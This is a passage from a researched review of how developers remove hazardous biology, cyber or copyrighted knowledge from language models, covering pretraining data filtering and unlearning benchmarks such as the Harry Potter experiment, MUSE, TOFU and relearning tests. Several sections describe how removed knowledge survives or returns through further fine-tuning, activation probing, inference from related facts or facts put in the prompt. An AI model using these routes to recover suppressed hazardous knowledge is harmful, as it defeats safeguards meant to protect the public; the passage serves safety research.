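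The comparison is weak evidence, though, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, and some other advantage in biology could have hidden a loss from the missing data. Testing a version of gpt-oss that differed only in being trained on all the biology data would have settled this, but OpenAI didn't report one. The comparison also doesn't test the CBRN filter separately, and because only some of the data was removed, it can't show the effect of removing it thoroughly. Several of the paper's biology tests also involve finding mistakes in protocols or explaining failed experiments, which takes reasoning as well as memory.

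Roland and colleagues provide a better-controlled test of partial removal. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens of specialist text. The specialist text consisted of papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a programming language. In one experiment, they labelled only half of the training data, so the filter missed about half of the specialist text. They measured the effect with a compute ratio:

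r = s(ℓ_filtered) / s(ℓ_unfiltered)

Here ℓ is a model's error in predicting new specialist text, and s(ℓ) is the number of training steps the unfiltered model needed to reach that error. A ratio of 1 means filtering had no effect. With half the labels missing, the ratio was 0.85, so the filtered model predicted specialist text as well as the unfiltered one had after 85% of its training. This fits OpenAI's result, and in this experiment the models differed only in their training data.

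Roland and colleagues also removed whole collections and left the general web text alone, which is close to removing primary sources and keeping derivative texts. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they kept the virology papers and removed the other three collections. The filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones as size increased, which might suggest that web pages can't replace the papers.

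But the test measured how well the models predicted the text of similar papers and code, not whether they had learned particular facts. Much like the models that Lee and colleagues trained on explanations, a model trained only on popular accounts of a subject may learn its main findings and still predict a specialist's wording poorly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the models learned about these subjects from the web text.

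### A term list run over all the text

O'Brien and colleagues searched all their training data for hazardous biology. They started with 24,453 scientific papers from WMDP, a public collection of questions and texts for testing knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. A language model extracted key terms from the papers, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.

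The terms came from the papers, but the search covered general web text, so the filter could also remove derivative texts that used the technical vocabulary. A filter built the same way from research papers on cheesemaking would remove a hobbyist's post that mentions both rennet and lactic cultures, even if the hobbyist had never read a paper. It would keep a memoir about a grandmother who warmed the milk, waited for it to set and hung it in a cloth, although the memoir describes much of the same process.

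During the main part of training, both versions of the filter removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. They differed only in the final phase, when the researchers increased the share of high-quality and specialist text. In that phase, the strong filter again removed everything the list flagged, 9.36% of the total. The weak filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half, so this filter removed only 4.96% of the total. The researchers had trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, including biology texts labelled by experts. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

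The filters deliberately removed too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% for the classifier. At that precision, about five of every nine documents it flags don't belong to the target subject. The term list was presumably even less precise, since the classifier was meant to clear documents that the list had flagged by mistake.

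O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' remaining knowledge with two kinds of question. In a fill-in test of 1,076 questions, they measured the probability a model assigned to each possible answer without showing it the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance. They did better on 868 multiple-choice questions, but worse than the unfiltered model. Models with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, scored lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice test but higher on the fill-in test.

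Models can sometimes guess the right option on a multiple-choice question from clues in the answers, so the results don't necessarily mean that hazardous facts got through the filter. Another experiment supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. The models' scores often rose, although false text about biology shouldn't teach them the right answers. The researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with the concepts to guess better.

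Filtering had little effect on the general tests, which covered subjects from law to everyday physical reasoning. The filtered models also withstood about 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards. This suggests that the knowledge was missing, since suppressed knowledge tends to return quickly. The researchers don't consider 300 million tokens a large amount for a determined attacker, but they think suitable text could be hard to get.

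These results are good evidence that a content filter can remove enough derivative texts to keep a subject out of a model. If many web pages had restated the tested facts in words the list missed, the filtered models should have done better on the fill-in test. The results don't show how many such pages there were to begin with.

The experiment also had advantages that a developer usually wouldn't. The papers that supplied the filter's terms came from the same project as the test questions, so the filter matched the test unusually well. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak. The researchers trained it only until it answered about half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

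### Anthropic's smaller reduction

Chen and colleagues used a classifier to score pretraining documents for harmful CBRN content and removed those that scored above a threshold. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of examples of unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%.

They describe this as a 33% reduction. A model that guesses gets 25% of four-option questions right, so they count only the part of the score above 25%:

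(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filter's effect is smaller than the headline figure suggests. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this calculation, the unfiltered model could answer only about 12 questions in every 100 without guessing, and the filtered model about 8. So the filter left about two-thirds of that knowledge in place.

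Each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the fall is probably real, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. The researchers also tried several thresholds and reported full results for one that worked well, which may have made the filter look slightly better than it would in a new test.

The most useful part of the experiment for judging other filters is how the researchers chose their classifier. They had no labelled documents to test their candidates on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models, wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests wrote harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The researchers then graded each classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

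F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.96, when the researchers gave it a written description of the forbidden content. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they added it as a second step after the small model. The small model worked better alone. A model trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on CBRN questions than one trained with no filter, even though the second step should have made the filter more accurate.

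Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. An answer to an exam question is short and stays on one subject, while a real web page might be a news story with one technical paragraph or a forum thread in which someone half remembers a paper. They also think that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. A developer therefore can't use a high score on synthetic examples to predict with much confidence how many derivative texts a filter will catch, and would need to label a sample of real ones to measure this.

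Anthropic's filter reduced hazardous knowledge much less than O'Brien and colleagues' filter seems to have done, though the comparison is rough because the models and tests differed. One likely reason is that Anthropic specifically targeted harmful information, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' term list removed most text that used the subject's vocabulary. A narrow filter leaves more of the surrounding science, including texts that contain part of a hazardous fact or let a model infer it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

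### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or deletes whole pages. One of Rathi and Radford's example pages is about growing vegetables without soil, and mentions in passing that contaminated vegetables can make people ill. If the filter keeps the page, the model can learn from that remark, but deleting the page also removes all its information about the growing method.

A model can piece together knowledge from many such remarks. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Much of the information on the web about a research paper likewise appears as a sentence or two in a text about something else.

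Their alternative is to filter individual tokens. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of general biology, which is closely related. A classifier decides whether each token is medical by reading the words on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" could be about medicine or computers. The researchers then either replace the medical tokens with a placeholder or leave them visible without training the model to predict them. The rest of the page stays in the training data. Their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities.

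Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering while preserving more ability in biology. In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it removed far more medical ability. A document-filtered model of that size predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation, while a token-filtered model did only as well as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but the token-filtered ones were much worse at answering patients' questions in their own words.

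The figure of 7,000 refers to how accurately a model predicted medical text, not to how many facts it knew or how much work it would take to teach it medicine afterwards.

Token filtering still depends on good labels. When the researchers randomly changed some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by having the classifier flag anything that looked remotely medical, but then the models got worse at other subjects too. Because the classifier looks for words that express medical knowledge, it may also miss text that improves a model's medical ability without containing such words.

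### Hazardous text that the filter misses

Another approach assumes that some hazardous text will get past the filter and tries to control where the model stores what it learns from it. In the method that Shilov and colleagues call selective gradient masking, the developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Training then works as follows:

1. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved parameters.
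2. Text that the classifier is confident is harmless trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off.
3. All other text, including unwanted text that nobody has labelled, can change any of the parameters.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method works only if the unlabelled text mostly changes the reserved parameters, and Shilov and colleagues found that it does. Once the labelled text has made the reserved parameters good at a subject, the model tends to use them for other texts on that subject too, so the last step removes most of what it learns from those texts.

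They first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. Judged by its predictions, the final model had learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. An ordinary filter would have left all 144 million tokens in as normal training text.

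Their second test, on Wikipedia, is closer to the problem of derivative texts. The researchers tried to remove biology, using a classifier that gave each article one main topic. Articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment also contain biology, so removing only the biology articles left much of it in the data. A stricter filter removed those articles too. Masking made the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did, but left it better at predicting text on the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The model trained with masking needed about 5% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

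Roland and colleagues developed a similar method, with a separate removable module for each subject. In their experiment with half of the labels missing, the method reduced the compute ratio for the removed subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

These methods might handle derivative texts well, but the experiments don't test the hardest cases. An unlabelled Spanish story looks much like a labelled one, and Roland and colleagues' unlabelled papers came from the same collections as the labelled papers. A plain-language account of a technical paper may look more like an ordinary news story, so a model might store what it learns from it in its general parameters, which remain after the reserved ones are removed. Shilov and colleagues' largest model also had only 254 million parameters, and they measured how well it predicted text rather than how well it answered questions.

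### Does filtering work better or worse in larger models?

In several experiments, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models also learn subject-specific knowledge, and filtering removes the text they would learn it from.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, found the same pattern outside language. Removing viral proteins from training data made models worse at tasks on viral proteins but largely preserved their performance on others. However, further training could restore the lost performance at modest cost for someone with relevant data.

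But larger models may need better filters. Earlier experiments showed that larger models can recall rarer facts, so they may learn from the few documents that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew. Rathi and Radford think the trend in their results could reverse in sufficiently capable models.

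These views are less contradictory than they seem, because a filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one while still learning more itself. Suppose that the error on the removed subject falls as C^(−α) in an unfiltered model and as C^(−β) in a filtered one, where C is the amount of training computation and β is smaller than α. The unfiltered model could then match the filtered one with less computation, by a factor that grows in proportion to

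C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, a hundredfold increase in computation makes this factor ten times larger, though the filtered model's error still falls as computation increases. A developer worried about weapons needs to find out whether the filtered model has enough knowledge to be dangerous, not how far it lags behind the unfiltered model.

None of these language-model experiments included a matched comparison above 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for a recent commercial model, at least 18 times as much. If hazardous knowledge made up the same share of both collections, a filter with the same recall would miss at least 18 times as many hazardous documents in the larger one. The filter would need much higher recall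 to miss only the same number.

### What the leading companies disclose

The companies with the largest models publish very little about their filters. OpenAI's description of gpt-oss is unusual because it names hazardous biosecurity knowledge as a target. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (a document about a model's training and risks) mentions classifiers that help keep out "harmful or sensitive content", such as sexual material involving minors. OpenAI describes the training text for GPT-6 Astra only as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods.

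These descriptions don't give the share of text removed, the filters' recall or a comparison with an unfiltered model. They could fit either a thorough search for derivative texts or a light filter that catches only the most obvious documents. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies have the resources for such research but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

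Anthropic's releases suggest that it doesn't rely on filtering alone. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In the previous version, Fable and Mythos had identical parameters. The extra safeguards would have little purpose if filtering had already removed the relevant abilities. Anthropic evidently expects its models to know hazardous things, or to be able to work them out, despite any filtering of their training data.

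### The cost to legitimate biology

Much of the knowledge used to make vaccines can also be used to make weapons, so filtering out knowledge for one tends to remove knowledge for the other. In published tests, this loss appears small. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on ordinary chemistry and biology questions at the threshold they chose, although performance in these subjects fell most when they filtered more aggressively. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering lowered biology scores only slightly.

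But these were mainly exam questions, and a model can pass a college biology exam without knowing what a virologist needs. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology to check for damage to harmless knowledge. They left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the test didn't measure the losses a virus researcher would notice most. If more than half of the flagged documents were outside the target, the filter may also have removed many harmless details that exams don't cover.

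In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, removing only the biology articles made the model somewhat worse at predicting text on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Removing the articles on those subjects too, because they also contain biology, did more damage. Developers filtering out weapons knowledge face the same tradeoff between removing more of it and preserving useful knowledge whenever a hazardous fact also appears in a clinical guideline or a textbook.

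The problem may be worse in cybersecurity. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether filtering can limit skills as closely connected as attacking and defending computer systems. An administrator has to understand how an attack works to stop it, so security advisories and defensive tutorials carry much of the knowledge that a filter would target. Removing that knowledge from the training data would also remove a lot of what defenders use.

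Mistakes in a training-data filter are also hard to correct. Anthropic found that the classifier screening Claude Fable 5's biology answers was blocking too many benign uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. If a filter had removed the same knowledge before training, Anthropic would have had to teach it to the model afterwards or train a new model.

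A developer could avoid part of the loss to legitimate researchers by offering two versions of a model, one with the specialist knowledge and one without it. With selective gradient masking or Roland and colleagues' modules, a single training run produces both. Vaccine researchers could use the version with the knowledge after the developer had checked who they were, and everyone else would use the other. This depends on deciding fairly who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a student or a small laboratory in a poor country might find it hard to qualify.

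How much loss is acceptable also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous answers and loosen the rules if they turn out to be too strict. Once it publishes the parameters, anyone can remove those safeguards, but knowledge the model never learned is much harder to add. Filtering out some useful virology may therefore be worthwhile for an open-weight model even if it wouldn't be for the same company's online service.

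## Unlearning with the original texts as the target

Developers can't be expected to filter the data and train a new model each time someone objects to a finished one, so researchers have looked for less computationally intensive ways to remove knowledge from a trained model.

Most of these methods combine a forget set with a retain set, which contains text the model should still handle as well as before. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, describe the general aim as finding the parameters θ that minimise

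E_forget[ℓ_adv(x; θ)] + E_retain[ℓ_reg(x; θ)]

The first term is an average over the forget set and gets smaller as the model does worse on it, while the second is an average over the retain set and gets smaller as the model does better. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, the developer lowers the first term by running ordinary training in reverse, which makes the actual next words in forget-set passages less likely.

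When an author asks for a book's removal, the obvious forget set is the book, but the method then acts directly only on the book's own sentences. For example, reverse training on the full text of *Jane Eyre* makes "I married him" a less likely continuation of "Reader". A question about whom Jane marries uses different words, and so does a study guide's account of the wedding. The change may carry over to these, but nothing in the first term requires it. The second term can even work against it. If the retain set is a sample of Wikipedia that includes the article on the novel, training will preserve the model's knowledge of the plot.

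### The Harry Potter experiment

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, the best-known early attempt, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the *Harry Potter* novels from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Meta had used more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train the model, and the unlearning took about one hour. The forget set combined 2.1 million tokens from the books with another million from machine-written discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries about them, so almost a third of it was derivative text.

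Eldan and Russinovich found that reverse training worked badly. If a character says "My name is Harry", punishing the model for predicting "Harry" mostly damages its grasp of the words "my name is". They decided to give the model something else to predict. GPT-4 listed names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggested an ordinary replacement for each, about 1,500 in all, so that Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy". The researchers also trained a second copy of the model further on the forget set, which made it even more inclined to write about Harry Potter. They then calculated a generic prediction for each word:

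v_generic = v_base − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_base)

Here v_base is the original model's score for a possible next word after the names are replaced, v_reinforced is the second copy's score on the unaltered text, and α was 5. The formula lowers the score of any word that the second copy favours more strongly than the original model does. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model to make the generic predictions on the unaltered text.

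To measure how much knowledge of the books remained, the researchers had the model complete 300 prompts based on passages from them. GPT-4 graded the completions, and one that revealed a name or another unique detail counted five times as much as one that only had a similar theme. The resulting "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on seven general tests fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

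A few facts survived the unlearning. When asked for famous fictional schools, for example, the model still listed Hogwarts, though it attributed the school to a series called "Harry Hex". Eldan and Russinovich call these remnants "wikipedia-level knowledge" that doesn't require reading the books. They suspected the remnants came from texts on subjects their forget set didn't cover, such as merchandise and the theme park, but couldn't check this because they had no access to Llama 2's training data.

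Later tests found that much more had survived. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, also found that familiarity fell, by 77% in their measurements. But a model gets a high familiarity score by writing text full of Harry Potter terms, which the unlearning had trained it not to do. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and better on questions that required a short written answer. For easy questions, simple classifiers could also recover the right answer from its internal activity as accurately as from the original model's.

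Unlearning also reduced the model's knowledge of two related subjects, English mythology and the making of the *Harry Potter* films, while leaving much of its knowledge of the books' contents intact.

We can't tell whether the surviving knowledge came from derivative texts or from the novels themselves, because the forget set contained both and the method mostly changed how the model wrote. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) attributes the difficulty of the removal to how much *Harry Potter* material is on the web. Eldan and Russinovich expected non-fiction to be harder, since it has fewer distinctive names like "Quidditch" to replace.

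### Scoring wording and facts separately

Testing wording and facts separately would have revealed the problem sooner. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this with BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* novels. To test wording, it gives a model the start of a passage and compares the model's continuation with the original. To test facts, it asks questions that GPT-4 wrote from the passages and compares the model's answers with GPT-4's. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages of ROUGE, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order.

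For the novels, they started with a model that had not seen the books in pretraining and fine-tuned it on the novels and a fan-written wiki about them. They also fine-tuned a reference model on the wiki alone. The forget set was the novels and the retain set was the wiki, so the benchmark includes derivative texts but treats them as something to keep. These are some of the results:

| Model | Wording of the novels | Facts from the novels | Facts from the fan wiki |
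|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels and the wiki | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Trained on the wiki only | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing on the wiki | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| After a simplified *Who's Harry Potter?* method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

In the last row, the model has lost nearly all of the wording but hardly any of the facts. The simplified method adjusts the model's predictions as it generates text and doesn't change its parameters, so it isn't a fair test of the original version. But another method produced a similar result on the news articles. It reduced the wording score from 58.4 to 1.2 but the score on facts only from 63.9 to 54.6. A model that had never trained on those articles scored 33.1 on their facts.

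Unlearning a forget set of primary sources can also remove the facts they contain. Gradient ascent removed the facts completely but ruined the model. With the penalty, it reduced the model's knowledge of the facts to below the reference model's level, but also cut the model's score on the wiki by almost half. Falling below the reference model isn't clearly a success, because it suggests that the unlearning also removed facts about the novels that a model could have learned from the wiki, which the developer was supposed to keep.

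A developer could add reviews, study guides and wiki pages to the forget set, but a larger forget set does more damage to what the model is meant to retain. The damage grew when the MUSE researchers increased the news text to be forgotten from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. It also grew when they made several removals in a row, as a developer might have to do when new derivative texts turned up.

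Newer methods do less damage. *GROM* (2026) reports a score of 65.56 on the material to be kept in the *Harry Potter* test, close to the MUSE model's 66.9 before unlearning. It changes only four layers near the model's output, so it may mainly stop the model from expressing the knowledge, which would still be present in earlier layers.

### Invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used invented subject matter to avoid uncertainty about where a model had learned something. GPT-4 generated 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers fine-tuned models on all the questions and answers, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

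They wanted to detect facts that survive after the exact wording has gone, so they used a paraphrase of each correct answer. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. The test compares the probability the model gives to a reworded version of this fact with the probabilities of similar sentences that are false, such as one saying that she writes romance:

R = average of P(false answer | question) / P(reworded true answer | question)

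They adjust each probability for the length of the answer. A low R means the model still favours the truth. They then use a statistical test to see whether the values of R distinguish the model from a reference model that never trained on the forgotten authors.

None of the four methods tested worked well. When Llama 2 had to forget only two authors, the test still easily distinguished it from the reference model. With larger forget sets, some models passed but were unusable, and one of them answered a question about an author's career by repeating the word "running". Performance dropped most on knowledge close to the forget set. In one case, answers about the other invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and general knowledge barely changed. Later methods did better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a score of 0.99 out of 1 on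 the two-author version.

Even a perfect score on TOFU would be weak evidence about derivative texts. Invented authors are useful because the researchers know "the exact and only source" of the model's knowledge about them. But there are no reviews or forum posts about the novels of an invented author like Carmen Montenegro, and the forget set contains every text the model was trained on about each author it must forget. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and they doubt what it would mean for a model to forget a president or a pop star. They also say that finding the right forget set is a separate problem, which TOFU leaves out. For a famous book, finding that set may be harder than unlearning it.

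TOFU also helps with interpreting MUSE. Before training on anything about the invented authors, Llama 2 scored 0.364 out of 1 on TOFU's version of ROUGE, simply because its wrong answers shared words with the right ones. MUSE calculates ROUGE a little differently, but some of the reference model's 28.9 on facts from the novels probably has the same cause, so the score doesn't show that the model learned half as much from the fan wiki as it would have from the novels. The questions can also depend on wording. One asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the expected answer is her exact remark about the frying pan, which a fan wiki is unlikely to quote.

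### Forget sets made of textbooks

If a novel's sentences are a poor list of its facts, a developer can write a forget set that states the facts directly. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only the name of a subject. The model divided the subject into ten topics, listed 800 points for readers from elementary school to PhD level, and wrote 4,000 short textbook chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set.

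They compared textbooks about *Harry Potter* with excerpts from the novels, using several unlearning methods. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when it reads text like the forget set, and ELM is another method based on fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a four-option *Harry Potter* quiz, a set of school mathematics problems and a broad test of academic subjects:

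| Model and method | Forget set | *Harry Potter* quiz | Mathematics | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | None | 75.6 | 75.3 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | Novels | 36.8 | 20.6 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | Textbooks | 26.2 | 73.3 | 61.1 |
| Mistral 7B, original | None | 71.7 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | Novels | 53.9 | 47.6 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | Textbooks | 36.0 | 44.0 | 58.1 |

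After unlearning with RMU and textbooks, Llama 3 did little better on the quiz than the 25% it would get by guessing, and it kept nearly all of its mathematical ability. When RMU was used with the novels instead, the model remembered more about Harry Potter and lost most of its mathematical ability. The difference in quiz scores was much smaller with a third method, which brought Llama 3's score down to 31.6% with the novels and 25.5% with textbooks.

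Zhu and colleagues think the variety of the textbook sentences helps. When they had GPT-4o-mini write the chapters without first listing topics and points, the text became more repetitive and the *Harry Potter* results got worse, but the cybersecurity results hardly changed. The textbooks may also have worked better because the quiz tests facts. Almost every sentence in a textbook states a fact, while much of a novel is dialogue and description that no quiz would cover.

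For hazardous biology, however, textbooks were usually a worse forget set than research papers selected by experts. Zhu and colleagues compared textbooks with the papers supplied as WMDP's forget set, using two models and three unlearning methods. The textbooks left the model with a higher score on WMDP's questions in four of the six cases, the same score in one and a lower score in one. The papers may have worked better because experts had chosen them to match what the questions cover.

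Unlearning with either kind of forget set could badly damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Mistral's score on college biology fell from 72.9% to 39.8–66.0% with textbooks and to 46.3–69.7% with papers. When researchers used textbooks to remove hazardous cyber knowledge, RMU hardly affected Mistral's score on general computer security, but the other two methods reduced it from 66.0% to 33.7% and 27.0%. Zhu and colleagues didn't test subjects close to *Harry Potter*, such as other fantasy novels, so the small drop in performance shown in the table may be misleading.

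A generated textbook can also contain only what the model writing it has learned. GPT-4o-mini has evidently learned a lot about *Harry Potter*. It would be much less useful for an obscure manual, and its chapters would probably omit details that derivative texts seldom mention. One solution is for the model being changed to write its own forget set. Mistral's own textbooks worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, though Llama 3's were worse for biology. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) also reports that a model forgot more when trained on its own text than on samples from Wikipedia or a broad collection of documents. But that method is designed to preserve a chosen subject, such as medicine, and remove much of the rest, so it is of little use to a developer who wants to keep the neighbouring knowledge.

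A fact may be easier to remove from a model that learned it from several paraphrases. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* compares models fine-tuned on one statement of each fact with models fine-tuned on several. Unlearning consistently worked better on the models trained on several. This is surprising, since restating a fact might seem to make it harder to remove. One possible explanation comes from the invented biographies, where varied wording led a model to connect a fact to the person rather than to the rest of a sentence. Unlearning might then need to break only that one connection. It is unclear whether the same is true of facts a model has read hundreds of times in pretraining.

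### Facts that follow from other facts

Even a forget set that covers every paraphrase of a fact may leave enough other information in the model to deduce it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If a model unlearns this but retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone who gets those two facts from the model can deduce that Camila is Wyatt's mother, assuming he is not her stepchild.

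Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned when it no longer follows from anything the model still knows. Let U be the set of facts a method has removed, and let U* be a smallest sufficient set, meaning one that blocks every deduction of the target and has no unnecessary members. There are often several such sets, so they use the one that the method came closest to removing:

recall = max over U* of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

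In the example, removing the target and either of the other two facts is enough. A method that removes only the target has a recall of one half, while one that removes all three has full recall but loses one fact unnecessarily. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside U* that the model still knows, so it reflects this loss.

They tested four methods on a family tree of 100 invented people, with 400 relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of deduction. In each test, the method had to remove a single relationship. These are the average accuracies when recall was at least 0.8:

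| Method | GPT-2 XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

In the best case, the model lost 23% of the other facts when one relationship was removed. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so most of the loss came from blocking the deductions. Blocking them can require removing more than ten facts in a closely connected family. The damage was again mostly to closely related facts. With gradient ascent, the Llama models kept over 80% of the facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, but only about 60% of the family relationships.

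A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard, because the target still follows from what the model knows unless the model has completely unlearned at least one sufficient set. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues count any deduction the rules allow, whether or not the model can make it. Earlier experiments showed that models often fail to combine newly learned facts unless they write out the steps. But someone questioning the model could make the deduction for it.

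Most real knowledge has no complete list of rules, so a developer can't calculate which facts to remove. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) warns that a fact missing from a model's direct answers may still be recoverable from related knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact back to the premises that support it and cutting only some of them. In the library example, the choice is between cutting the county's rule and cutting the market day.

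### Whether the information leaves the parameters

Unlearning can fail even when the forget set directly states the fact in question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the parameters of the trained model and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. The information has gone only if

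I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the parameters whether the original model had learned 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested for its effects. After unlearning, they trained the model on some facts and tested it on others, chosen to be practically impossible to infer from the first set. If the model did well on these, the information must still have been in its parameters. For facts learned in pretraining, the training recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, as long as the unlearning had done little other damage to the model.

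The 88% figure overstates how much knowledge remained, because the questions were multiple choice and some correct answers would come from guessing. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be 52.8%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 35 points for the original model and 27.8 afterward, so about 79% of the knowledge would remain.

The unlearning in this experiment targeted the same facts that later reappeared, so derivative texts missing from the forget set can't explain why they returned. A developer could include every review, summary and forum post about a book in the forget set and still only suppress the information in them. Filtering pretraining data has a clear advantage here, because a model can't retain knowledge it never learned.

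Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when researchers test it on facts added by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. TOFU, MUSE and the family tree all use facts added by fine-tuning, so their results may be too optimistic. *K-Bench* (2026) raises the related concern that methods that change a model's parameters rely on the assumption that its answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what it still knows. The *Harry Potter* experiment had already shown how much the results depend on the choice of questions.

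### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even if unlearning made a model identical to one that had never seen the forget set, the model could still use the removed knowledge, because a user can put it back in the prompt. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental.

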